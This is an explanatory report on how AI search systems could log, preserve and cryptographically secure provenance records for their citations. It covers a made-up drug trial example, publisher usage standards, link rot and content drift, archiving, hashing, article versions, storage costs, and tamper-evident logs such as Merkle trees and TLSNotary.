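Here is a record for the drug A answer, with made-up values. It omits the other search results, which a complete record would list in the same way.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Query | drug A blood pressure trial |
| Address requested | DOI 10.5555/bp.118 |
| Address reached | journal.example/bp/118/full |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:02:11 UTC; live page |
| Fetch status | 200 (success); 41,200 characters extracted |
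| Title received | Drug A for hypertension: a 12-week randomised trial |
| Persistent identifier received | 10.5555/bp.118 |
| Version | Version of record, 4 May 2026 |
| Content hash | 7b1e…c40a (page); 93d5…18fe (extracted text) |
| Passage 4 | Characters 6,310 to 6,980, "Methods". Returned: yes. In context: no. Cited: no. Shown: no. |
| Passage 12 | Characters 21,450 to 22,020, "Results". Returned: yes. In context: yes. Cited: yes. Shown: yes, as a link. |
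| Claim | Characters 1 to 54 of the answer: "Drug A lowers systolic blood pressure by about 7 mmHg." Cites passage 12. |
| Identifier printed in the answer | 10.5555/bp.118 |
| Model and software | Name and version of the model, search engine, text extractor, page splitter and passage selector |

The record links the claim, which is the first 54 characters of the answer, to passage 12. To check it, a reader opens a saved copy of the extracted text, confirms that its hash begins with 93d5 and ends with 18fe (in practice, a program would compare the whole hash), and goes to character 21,450. According to the passage there, systolic pressure fell by 7 mmHg more with drug A than with a placebo, which supports the number in the claim.

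The reader may also wonder why the answer does not mention age. The age limit is in passage 4, which the fetch returned but the software did not place in the context. The model never received it, so the developer should look at how the software selects passages. If passage 4 had been in the context, the model would have left out a limit it had been given, and better selection would not help. A reader with only the answer and the article could not tell these two cases apart.

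### A swapped DOI

If only the identifier printed in the answer changed, to 10.5555/eye.207, a valid DOI that belongs to a study of eye surgery, a link checker would pass it because the page loads. A program with the record could detect the error by comparing the identifier printed in the answer with the identifier received. The record also points to the correct DOI, so the program could repair the citation as well as flag it.

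COUNTER, the organisation that sets the rules for how publishers report content usage to libraries, proposes to catch such cases with a hash. Its *Standards for Provenance, Attribution, and Usage in the AI Ecosystem*, a summary of workshops on AI and scholarly publishing, calls them the "DOI swap problem" and recommends checking the retrieved document against the version of record. A publisher would register a hash for each article alongside its DOI. Here the DOI in the answer belongs to the eye study, so a checker who looked up the hash registered for it would find that it differs from the hash of the document the system retrieved.

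The hash is useful when a document arrives without an identifier, or when the checker has reason to doubt the one it has. But publishers often offer an article as a web page, a PDF and an XML file, which all have different hashes. Unless they register the hash of every format, a checker who finds a mismatch could mistake a change of format for a swapped document.

The hash does not detect one kind of swap. Suppose the model recalls the wrong DOI from memory and the system then fetches the page it leads to. The system now has the genuine eye study, and the study's hash and identifier both agree with the DOI in the answer. Only the title and text show that this is not the trial the answer describes. The record should therefore include the title as received, and a checker should compare it with any title the answer gives.

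### How existing designs compare

The hash is part of a larger proposal from the same workshops, which were summarized in June 2026. The proposal describes a minimum provenance payload, a set of fields that would accompany scholarly content whenever a publisher supplies it to an AI system. The provisional fields are a persistent identifier, a content hash, a digital signature, the source location, the time of access, version information and an identifier for the component, such as a table, image or methods section. NISO has agreed to lead the work of deciding which fields to require.

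Component identifiers would work better than character positions, because "the methods section" remains meaningful after a publisher reformats the article. COUNTER notes that full-text XML is easier for AI systems to use than PDF, but usually lacks component identifiers. The payload also records little about what happens after delivery. It has no field for the query, the context or the claim, and it would not cover an ordinary web page whose owner doesn't know about it.

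SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights), a coalition of news publishers, released version 1.0 of its Content Telemetry Standard on 2 October 2026. Telemetry here means reports that an AI system sends to a publisher about the publisher's content. According to the announcement quoted in *Controlling the Machines* (Sweeting, 2026), the standard covers five events: an AI system retrieves content, grounds an answer in it, cites it, presents it, or a user engages with it. Press Gazette's article on the June draft, *SPUR publishes common language for tracking AI use of publisher content*, gives clicking, copying and sharing as examples of engagement.

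These categories keep the four events apart and add a fifth, but accounts of the standard use the word "grounded" in two ways. In the announcement, grounded content is the underlying evidence or reference for an answer. *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes it as content that enters the context. Software can log what it places in the context, but it is much harder to tell whether the model then relied on that content as evidence. A publisher who takes "grounded" to mean "used as evidence" will overestimate how much its articles shaped the answers.

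OpenAttribution, a related project that publishes its own profile of the Content Telemetry standard, includes sample messages in its preview documentation. One sample grounding event contains the address of a headphone review, a field showing that the copy did not come from a cache, and the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) that the model took in, which was 4,200. The matching citation event labels the citation a paraphrase, gives the excerpt's length as 85 tokens and marks its position as "primary". A publisher could infer that most of the review was left out of the cited excerpt, but could not tell which 85 tokens the answer drew on or which of its sentences they were meant to support.

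The design gives each retrieval its own identifier, which the AI system can send when it requests a page. The publisher's server, or a network that delivers pages on its behalf, can log the same identifier, and someone can later check the AI system's record against that log. OpenAttribution's *Glossary* describes retrieval as the only stage that outsiders can observe without the AI system's cooperation. However, the newsletter News Machines points out that a system may serve an article a thousand times from a copy it fetched once, and the publisher's log will show only one visit.

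COUNTER's separate rules for AI usage, *Generative and Agentic AI usage metrics* (April 2026), produce totals and no individual records. They count an "investigation" each time a system uses a chunk of an item, or related information, to generate a response, and a "request" only if the system had access to the full text. If an answer uses seven chunks of one article, the publisher reports seven total investigations and one unique one, and the same numbers for requests. More investigations than requests would therefore suggest that systems were working from abstracts or other metadata.

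The rules exclude chunks that a system assessed but did not select for "final synthesis", on the grounds that they are noise. This is sensible for a library deciding which journals to keep, but it discards some of the best evidence for diagnosing errors, including passage 4 in the drug A example. COUNTER is considering an additional metric for everything a system assesses.

| | Minimum provenance payload | OpenAttribution preview | COUNTER AI metrics |
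|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One document or component | One event | Totals per item |
| Search query | No | No | No |
| Address and time of access | Yes | Yes | No |
| Version and content hash | Yes | None listed | No |
| Place within the document | Component | None listed | Component, optionally |
| Entered the context | No | Yes | Roughly, as "selected for final synthesis" |
| Cited | No | Yes | No |
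| Shown to the user | No | Yes | No |
| Exact claim that cites it | No | None listed | No |

The payload and the telemetry would complement each other well. A shared DOI could connect what the publisher supplied with what the system did with it, and OpenAttribution already has an optional field for one. Abu-Fadel reports that the final SPUR standard is easier than the draft to combine with provenance systems such as C2PA, which attaches signed information about origin to media files. Even together, the payload and telemetry would lack the link readers need most, from a passage to a particular claim. This is probably because they are intended for publishers and libraries that want to know how much AI systems use their content, rather than for readers who want to check one sentence.

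PROV, a general provenance model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, could express the missing link. It has three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as an article, a passage or an answer. An activity is something that happens over time, such as a search or the writing of an answer. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility. Standard relations connect them. In the drug A case, passage 12 "was derived from" the trial report, the writing activity "used" passage 12, the answer "was generated by" that activity, and the activity "was associated with" the model and the company that runs it.

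PROV also distinguishes using a source from deriving something from it, which a simple list of sources does not. An activity can use one entity and generate another without the second deriving from the first. A system can therefore log that passage 12 was available when the model wrote the answer without asserting that the answer came from it. (PROV's "used" is weaker than the causal sense that matters when identifying unused sources.) The drawback of PROV is its generality. It does not require a hash, a passage location or a fetch status, and two developers could describe the same retrieval so differently that no single program could check both records. It would work best as the structure for an agreed list of fields.

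### What AI platforms log today

Developers who build on the large companies' models already receive parts of such a record and could save all of these parts today. They include Anthropic's excerpts, OpenAI's list of search actions and Google's citation markers.

Important parts of the record are still missing. Anthropic encrypts the page text it returns, so a developer can't compute a comparable hash of what the model read or locate a passage in it. OpenAI's list of actions shows that the model opened a page but doesn't, on its own, show which parts of a long page entered the context. Google's markers connect a claim to a source, but a reader still has to find the passage. The companies' systems have to handle the text in readable form at some point, so they could log more than they pass on.

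A reliable log requires more than the technology to produce it. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, partly from four vendors' documentation, and found that 15 have a technical basis in commercial products, meaning that a major provider runs the underlying technology. The rating does not show that the resulting evidence is complete, and Ansari says it holds only if the company running the system cooperates. In Abu-Fadel's account, SPUR's technical lead, Alex Springer, says that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have started to introduce their own forms of usage reporting, which could leave publishers with several incompatible sets of numbers.

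### Lean and full records

A company could store the user's question, every retrieved page and the whole answer, or only a few facts about each citation. OpenAttribution defines four levels of detail. A "full" report contains the text of the prompt and the response, a "summary" report describes them, an "intent" report gives only the category of the request, and a "minimal" report identifies only the content involved.

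Privacy is the best argument for keeping retrieval records short. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles, and these details can end up in the search queries that a model writes. That makes the query one of the most revealing fields, though it is also one of the most useful for finding out why a search failed. The preview of the SPUR Coalition's *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile* limits the exposure by routing reports so that each publisher sees only the events about its own content. But its privacy setting is a minimum level of disclosure, which a publisher can write into a licence. An AI company may disclose more, and users might prefer a setting that limits how much it can disclose.

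Retrieval records take little storage if they leave out page text. If a research agent makes 150 tool calls, the highest number Onweller and colleagues allowed, and each returns ten results, it retrieves 1,500 results. At 500 bytes each, logging them all would take 750 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Storing the pages themselves takes much more space and raises copyright questions. FINOS also warns that tracking provenance and formatting citations can slow down a system's responses.

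A reasonable compromise is to log the events, identifiers, hashes and positions for everything a search or fetch returns, and to store the user's question and the query separately, with tighter access and earlier deletion. Publishers could receive a minimal version and auditors a fuller one. This record is enough to detect a swapped DOI or an unread source. But judging whether passage 12 supports the claim about drug A still requires the text between characters 21,450 and 22,020, which the journal's website may no longer have in that form.

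## Keeping a copy of the source as the system saw it

If the journal edits the drug A report after the model has read it, the hash in the retrieval record will no longer match the page. The mismatch proves that something changed but not what, because nobody can turn a hash back into text. To tell whether the journal fixed a typo or rewrote the main result, a reader needs a captured copy, meaning the text or file of the source as the system received it.

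### How often cited pages change or disappear

Link rot is when an address stops leading to the page it once did, and content drift is when the address still works but shows something different. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) measured both in 4,795 links cited by AI systems. The links came from ExpertQA, a collection of AI answers from 2023 whose claims experts had checked, and Zhang fetched them all in October 2026. Going by status codes alone, 11.8% were dead. Other servers returned 200, the code for success, but sent an error message, an unrelated page or a placeholder. Including those, 16.0% of the links no longer led to the cited content.

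Zhang measured content drift by having a language model compare each claim with the passage from 2023 and with the current page. In 981 cases, the old passage had backed the claim and Zhang's program could still read the page. The page no longer backed the claim in 5.8% of them. Counting every 200 response as the real page would have raised the figure to 21.9%, because block pages and half-loaded pages don't back any claim. The program could check only 40.5% of all the claims and sources against a live page, so the drift in the remaining pages is unknown. Most of the failures occurred because sites blocked the program, barred it in their rules for crawlers or didn't respond.

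Studies of scholarly references have found much more drift. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites a 2016 study in which over 75% of references to web pages led to content that had changed. In a later study of theses, 23% of the links were dead and about half had drifted. Those studies looked for changes in the content, whereas Zhang counted only changes that left a claim unsupported, which probably explains much of the gap.

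Counts of dead links also depend heavily on how "dead" is defined. Law (2025), in *How Often Do AI Assistants Hallucinate Links?*, found that 2.38% of the addresses ChatGPT cited returned a 404. OtterlyAI, a company that sells citation tracking, puts ChatGPT's rate of dead citations at 25.1%, but it includes addresses that its program could not reach and redirects, which often lead to the same article at a new address.

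An auditor who fetches the cited pages later will miss many of them, including some that still exist. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, tried to download pages from 396,670 addresses that ten models had cited and succeeded for 58.3% of them. The failures were concentrated on forums and question-and-answer sites, which often block bots.

Fetching a page again straight after an answer may not recover the text the AI service used, because these services often work from copies they stored earlier. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, changed test pages on their own servers and then asked the services about them again. Anthropic's and xAI's services gave outdated answers for a day or more. OpenAI's began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, but about 60% of its follow-up answers were still out of date even after it had fetched the new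 page. The researchers also asked Anthropic's service about 90 public homepages that change often. It answered from a copy more than an hour old 65% of the time, and from one more than a week old 7% of the time. The time of an answer, or even of a logged fetch, is therefore weak evidence of which text the model used.

### What to keep, and where

Storing only the passages that entered the context takes the least space. For drug A, this would be the 570 characters of passage 12, exactly as the model received them. But the age limit was in passage 4, so a reader who had only passage 12 would not notice that the answer omitted it. Storing all the text that the software extracted from the page, 41,200 characters in this case, solves that problem and still takes very little space.

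A WARC (Web ARChive) file, the format web archives most commonly use, preserves more than extracted text. It contains what the server sent, including the page's code, images and response headers, and the time of each request. Replay software can use the file to show the page roughly as a visitor would have seen it. A WARC file often preserves figures, complicated tables and retraction banners that text extraction would lose.

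However, the model may have received less than the server sent. Chen and colleagues found that none of the services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI read text that a page adds with JavaScript, and that xAI's read only the first half megabyte of a long page. An auditor with only the WARC file might blame the model for ignoring a warning it never received. It is better to keep the extracted text as well, which the WARC format can store in its record type for converted content.

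Some developers could start keeping copies now. Anthropic encrypts the pages its search tool returns, but according to Chen and colleagues, its separate fetch tool gives developers the exact text and the time of retrieval.

A developer could also ask a public archive, such as the nonprofit Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, to capture the page. An outside archive's copy is more credible than the AI company's because the archive has no stake in whether the answer was right. More captures would also help people distinguish pages that have gone offline from pages an AI system invented, as Rao and colleagues tried to do with the Wayback Machine.

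The main weakness is that the archive fetches the page separately and saves whatever it shows at that moment. If the model used a day-old copy, the archive may save a correction that wasn't in that copy. Many publishers also block the archive because they fear that AI companies will use it to take their articles. Some 340 local news outlets do so, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). Fortune (2026) cites a Wired count of 241 sites, including the New York Times and USA Today. The Internet Archive responds that it limits and monitors automated access. Volume is also a problem, since an AI service that gives a million answers a day and reads 20 pages for each would need 20 million captures a day.

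Some sources already have a fixed version, such as a journal's version of record or a numbered revision of a Wikipedia article, but most web pages do not. Where a fixed version exists, an AI company can point to it with almost no effort and without storing anyone else's text. But readers then depend on the publisher to keep that version available. OtterlyAI found that 7.7% of the Wikipedia addresses that AI services cited did not lead to a live article, and when Wikipedia deletes an article, its old revisions also disappear from public view.

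A reasonable default would be to store the extracted text of every page that supplied a passage and note the fixed version where one exists. WARC files are worth the extra space when the evidence is in a figure or the stakes are high. Requests to a public archive make the most sense for the few citations that people are likely to dispute.

### Retrieving a page as of a date

Memento is an extension to HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request pages. It lets a program request a page as it was on a given date, and most public web archives support it. The program sends the page's address with the requested date in an extra header, *Accept-Datetime*. The archive returns a capture with the capture's own date in another header, *Memento-Datetime*. The archive can also supply a TimeMap, which lists every capture it has of that address, and other services combine these lists from several archives.

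Suppose a reader wants the drug A page as of 3 December 2026, when the model read it, and the archive has captures from 28 November and 9 December. The archive returns the closer one, from 28 November. If the journal corrected the article on 1 December, this capture has the old text, although the model may have read the new one. The reader should use the TimeMap to find the captures on either side of the date. If their text is identical, the page was probably the same on 3 December, though the journal could have changed it and changed it back.

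The same request can also return different captures at different times. In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) twice requested the August 2008 capture of a page from the Internet Archive. They received it the first time, but six weeks later the archive redirected them to a 2009 capture with different content. A citation of an archived page should therefore record both the date requested and the date of the capture received.

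### Hashing a page that keeps changing

A stored copy is most useful if a program can check whether it matches another copy. Suppose a program fetches the drug A report twice, five minutes apart. The hashes below are made up.

| | Fetched at 14:02 | Fetched at 14:07 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Register for the cardiology congress | Try our new blood pressure monitor |
| Article | Systolic pressure fell by 7 mmHg more with drug A than with placebo. | Systolic pressure fell by 7 mmHg more with drug A than with placebo. |
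| Footer | Page generated at 14:02:11 | Page generated at 14:07:45 |
| Hash of the whole page | 7b1e…c40a | e8f2…51bd |
| Hash of the normalised text | 93d5…18fe | 93d5…18fe |

The new advertisement and footer change the hash of the whole page. To get a stable hash, the software must first normalise the page, or reduce it to a standard form. Here it keeps only the body of the article, converts the characters to a single encoding, and replaces each run of spaces and line breaks with one space. It then hashes the result.

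An archived web page can produce a different hash each time it is downloaded, even though archived pages are supposed to stay fixed. Aturban and colleagues downloaded 16,627 archived pages 39 times each over 442 days. They left out parts they expected to change, such as the archives' own banners, but 88.45% of the pages still produced more than one hash, and about one in six of those produced a different hash every time. An archived US Fish and Wildlife Service page, for example, contained a script that picked one of three header images at random. The researchers hashed images and style sheets as well as text, so a hash of the article text alone should change less often. A company that holds the WARC file can avoid the problem by hashing the file itself, since nothing in it should change.

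Normalisation can also go too far. Each of these rules might seem harmless, but it would give two importantly different texts the same hash.

| Rule | Texts that become identical |
|---|---|
| Remove punctuation | "1.5 mg" and "15 mg" |
| Replace special characters with plain ones | "10⁶ cells" and "10&#54; cells" |
| Remove symbols | "−7 mmHg" and "7 mmHg" |
| Keep only the body of the article | An article with a "Retracted" banner and the same article without one |

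The second rule is dangerous in practice because Unicode's NFKC, a common setting for cleaning up text, turns a superscript 6 into an ordinary one. The last rule is probably the most serious, because a program that compared the hashes would report that a retracted article had not changed. The software should therefore normalise as little as possible, keep the hash of the original page too, and log any retraction or correction notice separately. Even when two normalised hashes match, it is still worth checking the stored copies before relying on a number or a dose.

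### Which version of the article

A reader with a perfect copy of an article still needs to know which version it is. Suppose the researchers who tested drug A first posted a preprint that reported a fall of 9 mmHg. They found a mistake during peer review, and the accepted manuscript gave 7 mmHg. An accepted manuscript is the text after review but before the journal edits and typesets it. The journal then published the version of record on 4 May. It might later issue a correction, which changes part of the article, or a retraction, which usually leaves the text online with a notice.

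An AI system could find the preprint in a repository, report a fall of 9 mmHg, and cite the DOI of the version of record. A reader who followed the link would see 7 mmHg and conclude that the system had misread the article, when it had read the preprint correctly but cited the wrong version.

NISO's revised recommendation on journal article versions (2026), published on 5 October, should make such mix-ups easier to detect. It replaces the 2008 version, which dates from a time when far fewer articles appeared as preprints. It defines terms for the stages of an article and explains how to express them in machine-readable formats. NISO says one goal of the revision was to recommend how to assign identifiers so that people can cite each version separately while indexes still add up the citations to the work as a whole.

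*AI Can Find the Article. Can It Tell Which Version It Used?* (Hargitt and Smith, August 2026) separates three questions: which work is this, what state is it in, and what did the AI system use? A DOI identifies the work. The NISO terms describe its state, together with version numbers that signal how substantial a change was. Only the AI system can report what it used, because a DOI may lead to the corrected article even if the system read an older copy elsewhere. Hargitt and Smith suggest that a citation should give at least the DOI and the version, and that the system should also keep a record of where it got the text.

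They don't test any AI products, and Hargitt, who co-chairs the NISO working group and heads a company that brings publishers' content into AI tools, has an interest in the outcome. Still, the Shannon citation had this problem, since it had no revision number.

Corrections and retractions also have to reach the AI system. Hargitt and Smith are most worried about licensed collections that an AI company copies once and then searches, because a later retraction will not appear in them unless someone sends an update. The NISO recommendation does not provide a way to send one. Publishers are developing an alert service for this purpose, and another service, GetFTR, supplies retraction and correction notices at the point of use. Looking up the live page reduces the risk, but judging by the delays Chen and colleagues measured, a new notice could still take a day or more to appear in an answer.

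When a notice arrives, the company should add it to the record and leave the captured copy unchanged. If it overwrote the copy with the corrected text, nobody could later tell whether the model had misreported the article or accurately reported an article that was wrong.

### Citing data that changes

Databases make this harder, because there may be no page to copy. Suppose a user asks how many trials of drug A are recruiting patients. The system queries a trial registry, gets 14 results and answers "14". A week later the same query returns 15. If the citation names only the registry, a reader who checks it then could wrongly conclude that the system miscounted.

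Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, points out that in such cases a system often needs to cite a query and its result, drawn from a source that may have several versions. If the registry keeps its old versions, the system can store the query and the version or time, and anyone can run the query again. If it doesn't, the system has to store the 14 results. A hash of the results helps in both cases, but the software should sort the rows first, since the same rows in another order would produce a different hash. The Research Data Alliance issued recommendations for citing changing data in 2025. As far as Silvello knows, current AI systems don't support citing the specific part of a dataset they used.

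A citation should give the time of the data, which can be much earlier than the time of the answer. Chen and colleagues repeatedly asked AI services for public values that only rise, such as the number of blocks in a blockchain. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven.

### How much storage this takes

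Suppose a service gives one million answers a day, reads 20 pages for each, and stores 100 KB of text per page. That comes to

1,000,000 × 20 × 100 KB = 2 TB a day.

The estimate for text is probably high, since the drug A report is only about 41 KB. The total depends much more on what the service keeps.

| What the service keeps | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five cited passages per answer, 2 KB each | 10 GB | 3.65 TB |
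| The text of all 20 pages, 100 KB each | 2 TB | 730 TB |
| All 20 pages with images, assuming 2 MB each | 40 TB | 14,600 TB |

Storing each text once and pointing to it from every answer that used it would reduce these totals. *Semantics Delivery Network* gives some idea of the possible savings.

*Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) reports that within a single task, 70% to 100% of the addresses a search agent draws on are new to it, but 32% to 55% of the passages for a new query have already come up. Looking for duplicate passages should therefore save more storage than looking for duplicate addresses. If a service removed 40% of its text as duplicates and compressed the rest to a third of its size, 2 TB would shrink to 400 GB.

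Even without those savings, the cost is modest. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing a year of page text (730 TB) would cost $14,600 a month, or about a twentieth of a cent per answer. A service with a billion answers a day would need a thousand times as much space, giving it a stronger reason to be selective about what it keeps.

### How long to keep copies

Companies should keep copies for at least as long as people are likely to question the answers. A user may notice a wrong opening time the same day, but a journal can take years to retract a paper, and a report written with an AI tool may stay in use that whole time. However, storing each copy costs money, and copyright and privacy law may require a company to delete some copies sooner.

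The company can keep different records for different lengths of time. It could keep the text of all retrieved pages for 90 days, which at 2 TB a day means storing 180 TB at a time. It could keep the text of cited pages for as long as the user can open the answer, and the cited passages, hashes and version details for several years after that. If someone disputes an answer, the company should not delete the copies used to produce it until the dispute is over.

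A hash remains useful after the copy is deleted. If the journal or an archive later produces its own copy of the drug A report, anyone can hash it and check whether it matches the text the system retrieved, provided the company has kept the software that extracted and normalised that text. The company should log each deletion with the date, the rule it followed and the hash of the deleted copy. Otherwise, an outsider could not distinguish routine deletion from the removal of an embarrassing page.

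## Making changes, forgeries and omissions detectable

A log of deletions helps only if the company that keeps it can't quietly rewrite it. Suppose the drug A answer leads to a complaint, and the retrieval record makes the company look bad. An employee could alter the record, for instance by swapping in a version of the trial report without the age limit. They could invent an entry to make it look as if the system had fetched a source that the model made up. Or they could leave the record out of what they hand over.

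A company can always change files on its own servers, but cryptography can make it very likely that someone notices, as long as people outside the company hold evidence that the company can't change.

The evidence needed depends on the claim. An unaltered record may still describe a page that never came from the journal, and a page from the journal's server may be a draft that the journal would not vouch for.

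| Claim | Evidence | Who has to take part, besides the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| The record has not changed since the company wrote it | Hash chains, Merkle trees, timestamps, public logs | Outsiders who keep the log's fingerprints |
| The page came from the named site | Proofs built on web encryption, or trusted hardware | A notary or a chip maker |
| The publisher stands behind the text | A digital signature on the text | The publisher |

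### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the record before it. Suppose the drug A retrieval is record 500, so record 501 contains its hash. If someone edits record 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the one in record 501. To hide the edit, they have to replace the hash in record 501, which changes record 501's own hash, so they have to update every later record too.

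A hash chain alone doesn't stop a company that controls the whole log from rewriting it, because a computer can recompute a million hashes in about a second. The chain becomes useful once an outsider has a copy of the latest hash. If an auditor receives the newest hash every evening, the company can't later change any entry logged before then without creating a mismatch with the auditor's copy.

Removing the newest records is harder to detect than removing one from the middle, because it leaves every link between the remaining records intact. Farley (2026) points this out in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, which proposes a format for records of what AI agents do. The newest records are often the ones a company would most want to delete. Farley's remedy is a signed statement of the number of records and the last hash, which someone must keep where the company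 can't rewrite it.

Chains are also slow to check. To confirm that record 500,000 belongs to a chain of a million records, a checker has to work through the half a million that follow it. Even at 32 bytes per record, the size of a common hash, checking one citation requires 16 MB of data.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. Software hashes each record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash is left, called the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven records. If H is the hash function and h1 to h7 are the hashes of the records, the tree looks like this:

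```
h12   = H(h1, h2)      h34  = H(h3, h4)     h56 = H(h5, h6)
h1234 = H(h12, h34)    h567 = H(h56, h7)
root  = H(h1234, h567)
```

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. For record 4, the company supplies h3, h12 and h567. The checker hashes record 4 to get h4, combines it with h3 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h567. If the result equals a root that the checker obtained independently, record 4 was in the log in exactly this form. To fake the proof, the company would need a different record that leads to the same root, and nobody knows how to find one if the hash function is sound.

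Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold. Twenty levels are enough for a million records, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Proving that one record is among a million therefore takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A service that reads 20 million pages a day would have 7.3 billion records after a year, and each proof would take only 33 hashes, or 1,056 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the company has only added records since an earlier date. Suppose the log had six records on Monday, when an auditor saved its root, and has seven on Tuesday. The company supplies h1234, h56 and h7. The auditor combines h1234 with h56 and gets Monday's root, so these two hashes represent Monday's records. The auditor then combines h56 with h7 to get h567, and h1234 with h567 to get Tuesday's root. Both roots depend on the same two hashes, so the first six records can't have changed.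 For a log of a million records, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

Software that builds the tree has to hash records differently from pairs of hashes. Otherwise, a forger could present a pair of hashes as if it were a record. Laurie and colleagues prevent this by putting a 0 byte in front of each record and a 1 byte in front of each pair before hashing.

### Timestamps

A root has no reliable date on its own, so a company could build a fictitious log today and date it last year. To prevent this, the company can send each new root to an independent timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs the root and time together, and returns the result. The authority never sees the records, and one timestamp covers every record under the root.

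A timestamp shows only that the records existed by a certain time. If the system read the drug A report at 14:02 and the company has its roots timestamped on the hour, an employee has 58 minutes to change the record without being detected. More frequent timestamps shorten that window. The company can also show that it didn't write a record too early by including in it a value that nobody could have predicted, such as the latest root of someone else's public log.

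### Public logs that outsiders watch

Someone still has to collect the roots and check them. Certificate Transparency does this for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. The companies that issue certificates sometimes give one to an impostor, by mistake or after a break-in, and the real owner of journal.example might never find out. Issuers therefore submit certificates to public logs built on Merkle trees. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to including the certificate. The owner can then search the logs for journal.example certificates that it did not request.

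The system works largely because browsers enforce it. Browsers are meant to refuse certificates that are missing from the logs, and Chrome and Safari already do so under the protocol's first version (version 2.0 is experimental). A chatbot app could similarly refuse to display a citation that comes without proof of logging. At 640 bytes, the proof is small enough to send with the answer, so a reader would not have to tell the log which answer they were checking.

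*Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) describes two kinds of outsiders who watch the logs. Auditors check the log itself, and if it deletes an entry, they can prove this beyond dispute. Monitors look for certificates that shouldn't exist, but they can't prove misconduct conclusively. Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. A log of AI retrievals would have the same two kinds of watchers. An auditor could prove that the company had removed a record, while a publisher who read the records about its own articles could say only that one of them looked wrong.

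A dishonest log operator can also show different people different trees. A regulator might see one with the drug A record while everyone else sees one without it, and each tree would be consistent with its own history. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem to other work, and until someone solves it, users have to trust each log. One remedy is to recruit independent witnesses, such as universities or national libraries. Each witness countersigns a new root only after checking that it is consistent with the last root the witness signed. If readers accept only roots that most of the witnesses have signed, the company can't maintain two histories without help from witnesses.

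A public log doesn't have to reveal what users asked, because the company can publish hashes and keep the records private. Hashing alone is not enough, because anyone who suspects that the query was "drug A blood pressure trial" can hash that phrase and compare the hashes. Farley's format has an optional mode that adds at least 16 random bytes, called a salt, to each field before hashing it, and arranges the fields in their own small Merkle tree. The company could then show the journal the address and time of a retrieval and prove that they belong to the record without disclosing the query.

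### Proving that a page came from the named site

Once the company commits to a record, these methods protect it, even if it was false from the start. An employee could write a fake trial report, log it as text received from journal.example, and obtain a valid inclusion proof.

A recording of the encrypted connection would not prove to outsiders what the server sent, either. When a system connects to journal.example over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, the server proves its identity with its certificate. The two sides then agree on secret keys, which they use to encrypt the page and detect changes made in transit. Because both sides have the same keys, the AI company could use them to produce a page that looks exactly as if the server had sent it.

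TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, solves this by bringing in a notary.

1. The company and the notary connect to the site together. Each holds only part of the secret keys, and the site sees one ordinary visitor.
2. They carry out the encryption steps jointly, using a technique that lets two parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs.
3. The company commits to the data it received before it has enough of the keys to forge anything.
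4. The notary signs a statement that names the site and the time and contains the company's commitment.
5. The company can later reveal the page, or only part of it, and anyone who trusts the notary can check it against the statement.

The journal doesn't have to change anything or even know about it. However, the notary and the company could forge a page if they colluded. The joint computation also takes far more time and data than a normal request, so it is suitable for a page likely to end up in a dispute, but not for 20 million pages a day. The proof covers only what the server sent, so it would be just as valid if a hacker had rewritten the article.

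Trusted hardware is faster. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter, then sign a statement that includes the program's hash. If that program fetches the page itself and signs what it receives, a checker who trusts the chip maker and has inspected the program can accept the result. However, researchers with physical access to servers have extracted secret keys from such processors, and an AI company has physical access to any servers it owns.

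*Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026) proposes a version for AI agents that run on Android phones. A secure chip in the phone signs a receipt containing the page's hash, and certificates that lead back to Google show that the signing key can't leave the chip. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show the app is genuine. A modified app could have the chip sign the hash of a page that the agent never fetched.

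### Proving that the publisher stands behind the text

Web servers send plenty of text that their owners would not vouch for, including error messages, reader comments and outdated copies. If the journal wants to vouch for the drug A report, it can sign the text together with the DOI, the version and the date. Anyone with the journal's public key can then check that a copy of the report matches what the journal signed, even if it came from a repository or a week-old cache. The minimum provenance payload has a field for such a signature.

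A signature on a whole PDF does little for a reader who has only the 570 characters of passage 12. The publisher could instead build a Merkle tree over the article's paragraphs and sign the root. A reader could then check any paragraph of a 64-paragraph article without the rest of the text, using six extra hashes, or 192 bytes. This works only if the extraction software preserves the paragraphs exactly, and the AI company still has to log any paragraphs it left out.

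C2PA's Content Credentials are the best-known system for signing media. A credential contains statements about who made a file and how they edited it, a hash that ties those statements to the content, and a signature. C2PA started with photographs and video, and most publishers that use it still use it for those. Version 2 of the specification extends to text, as Baskaran and colleagues note, and publishers can now embed a credential in plain text as invisible characters. But software that extracts or cleans up text often removes these characters, and a reader can't tell text that lost its credential from text that never had one. C2PA is therefore of limited use at present for the web articles that AI systems mostly read.

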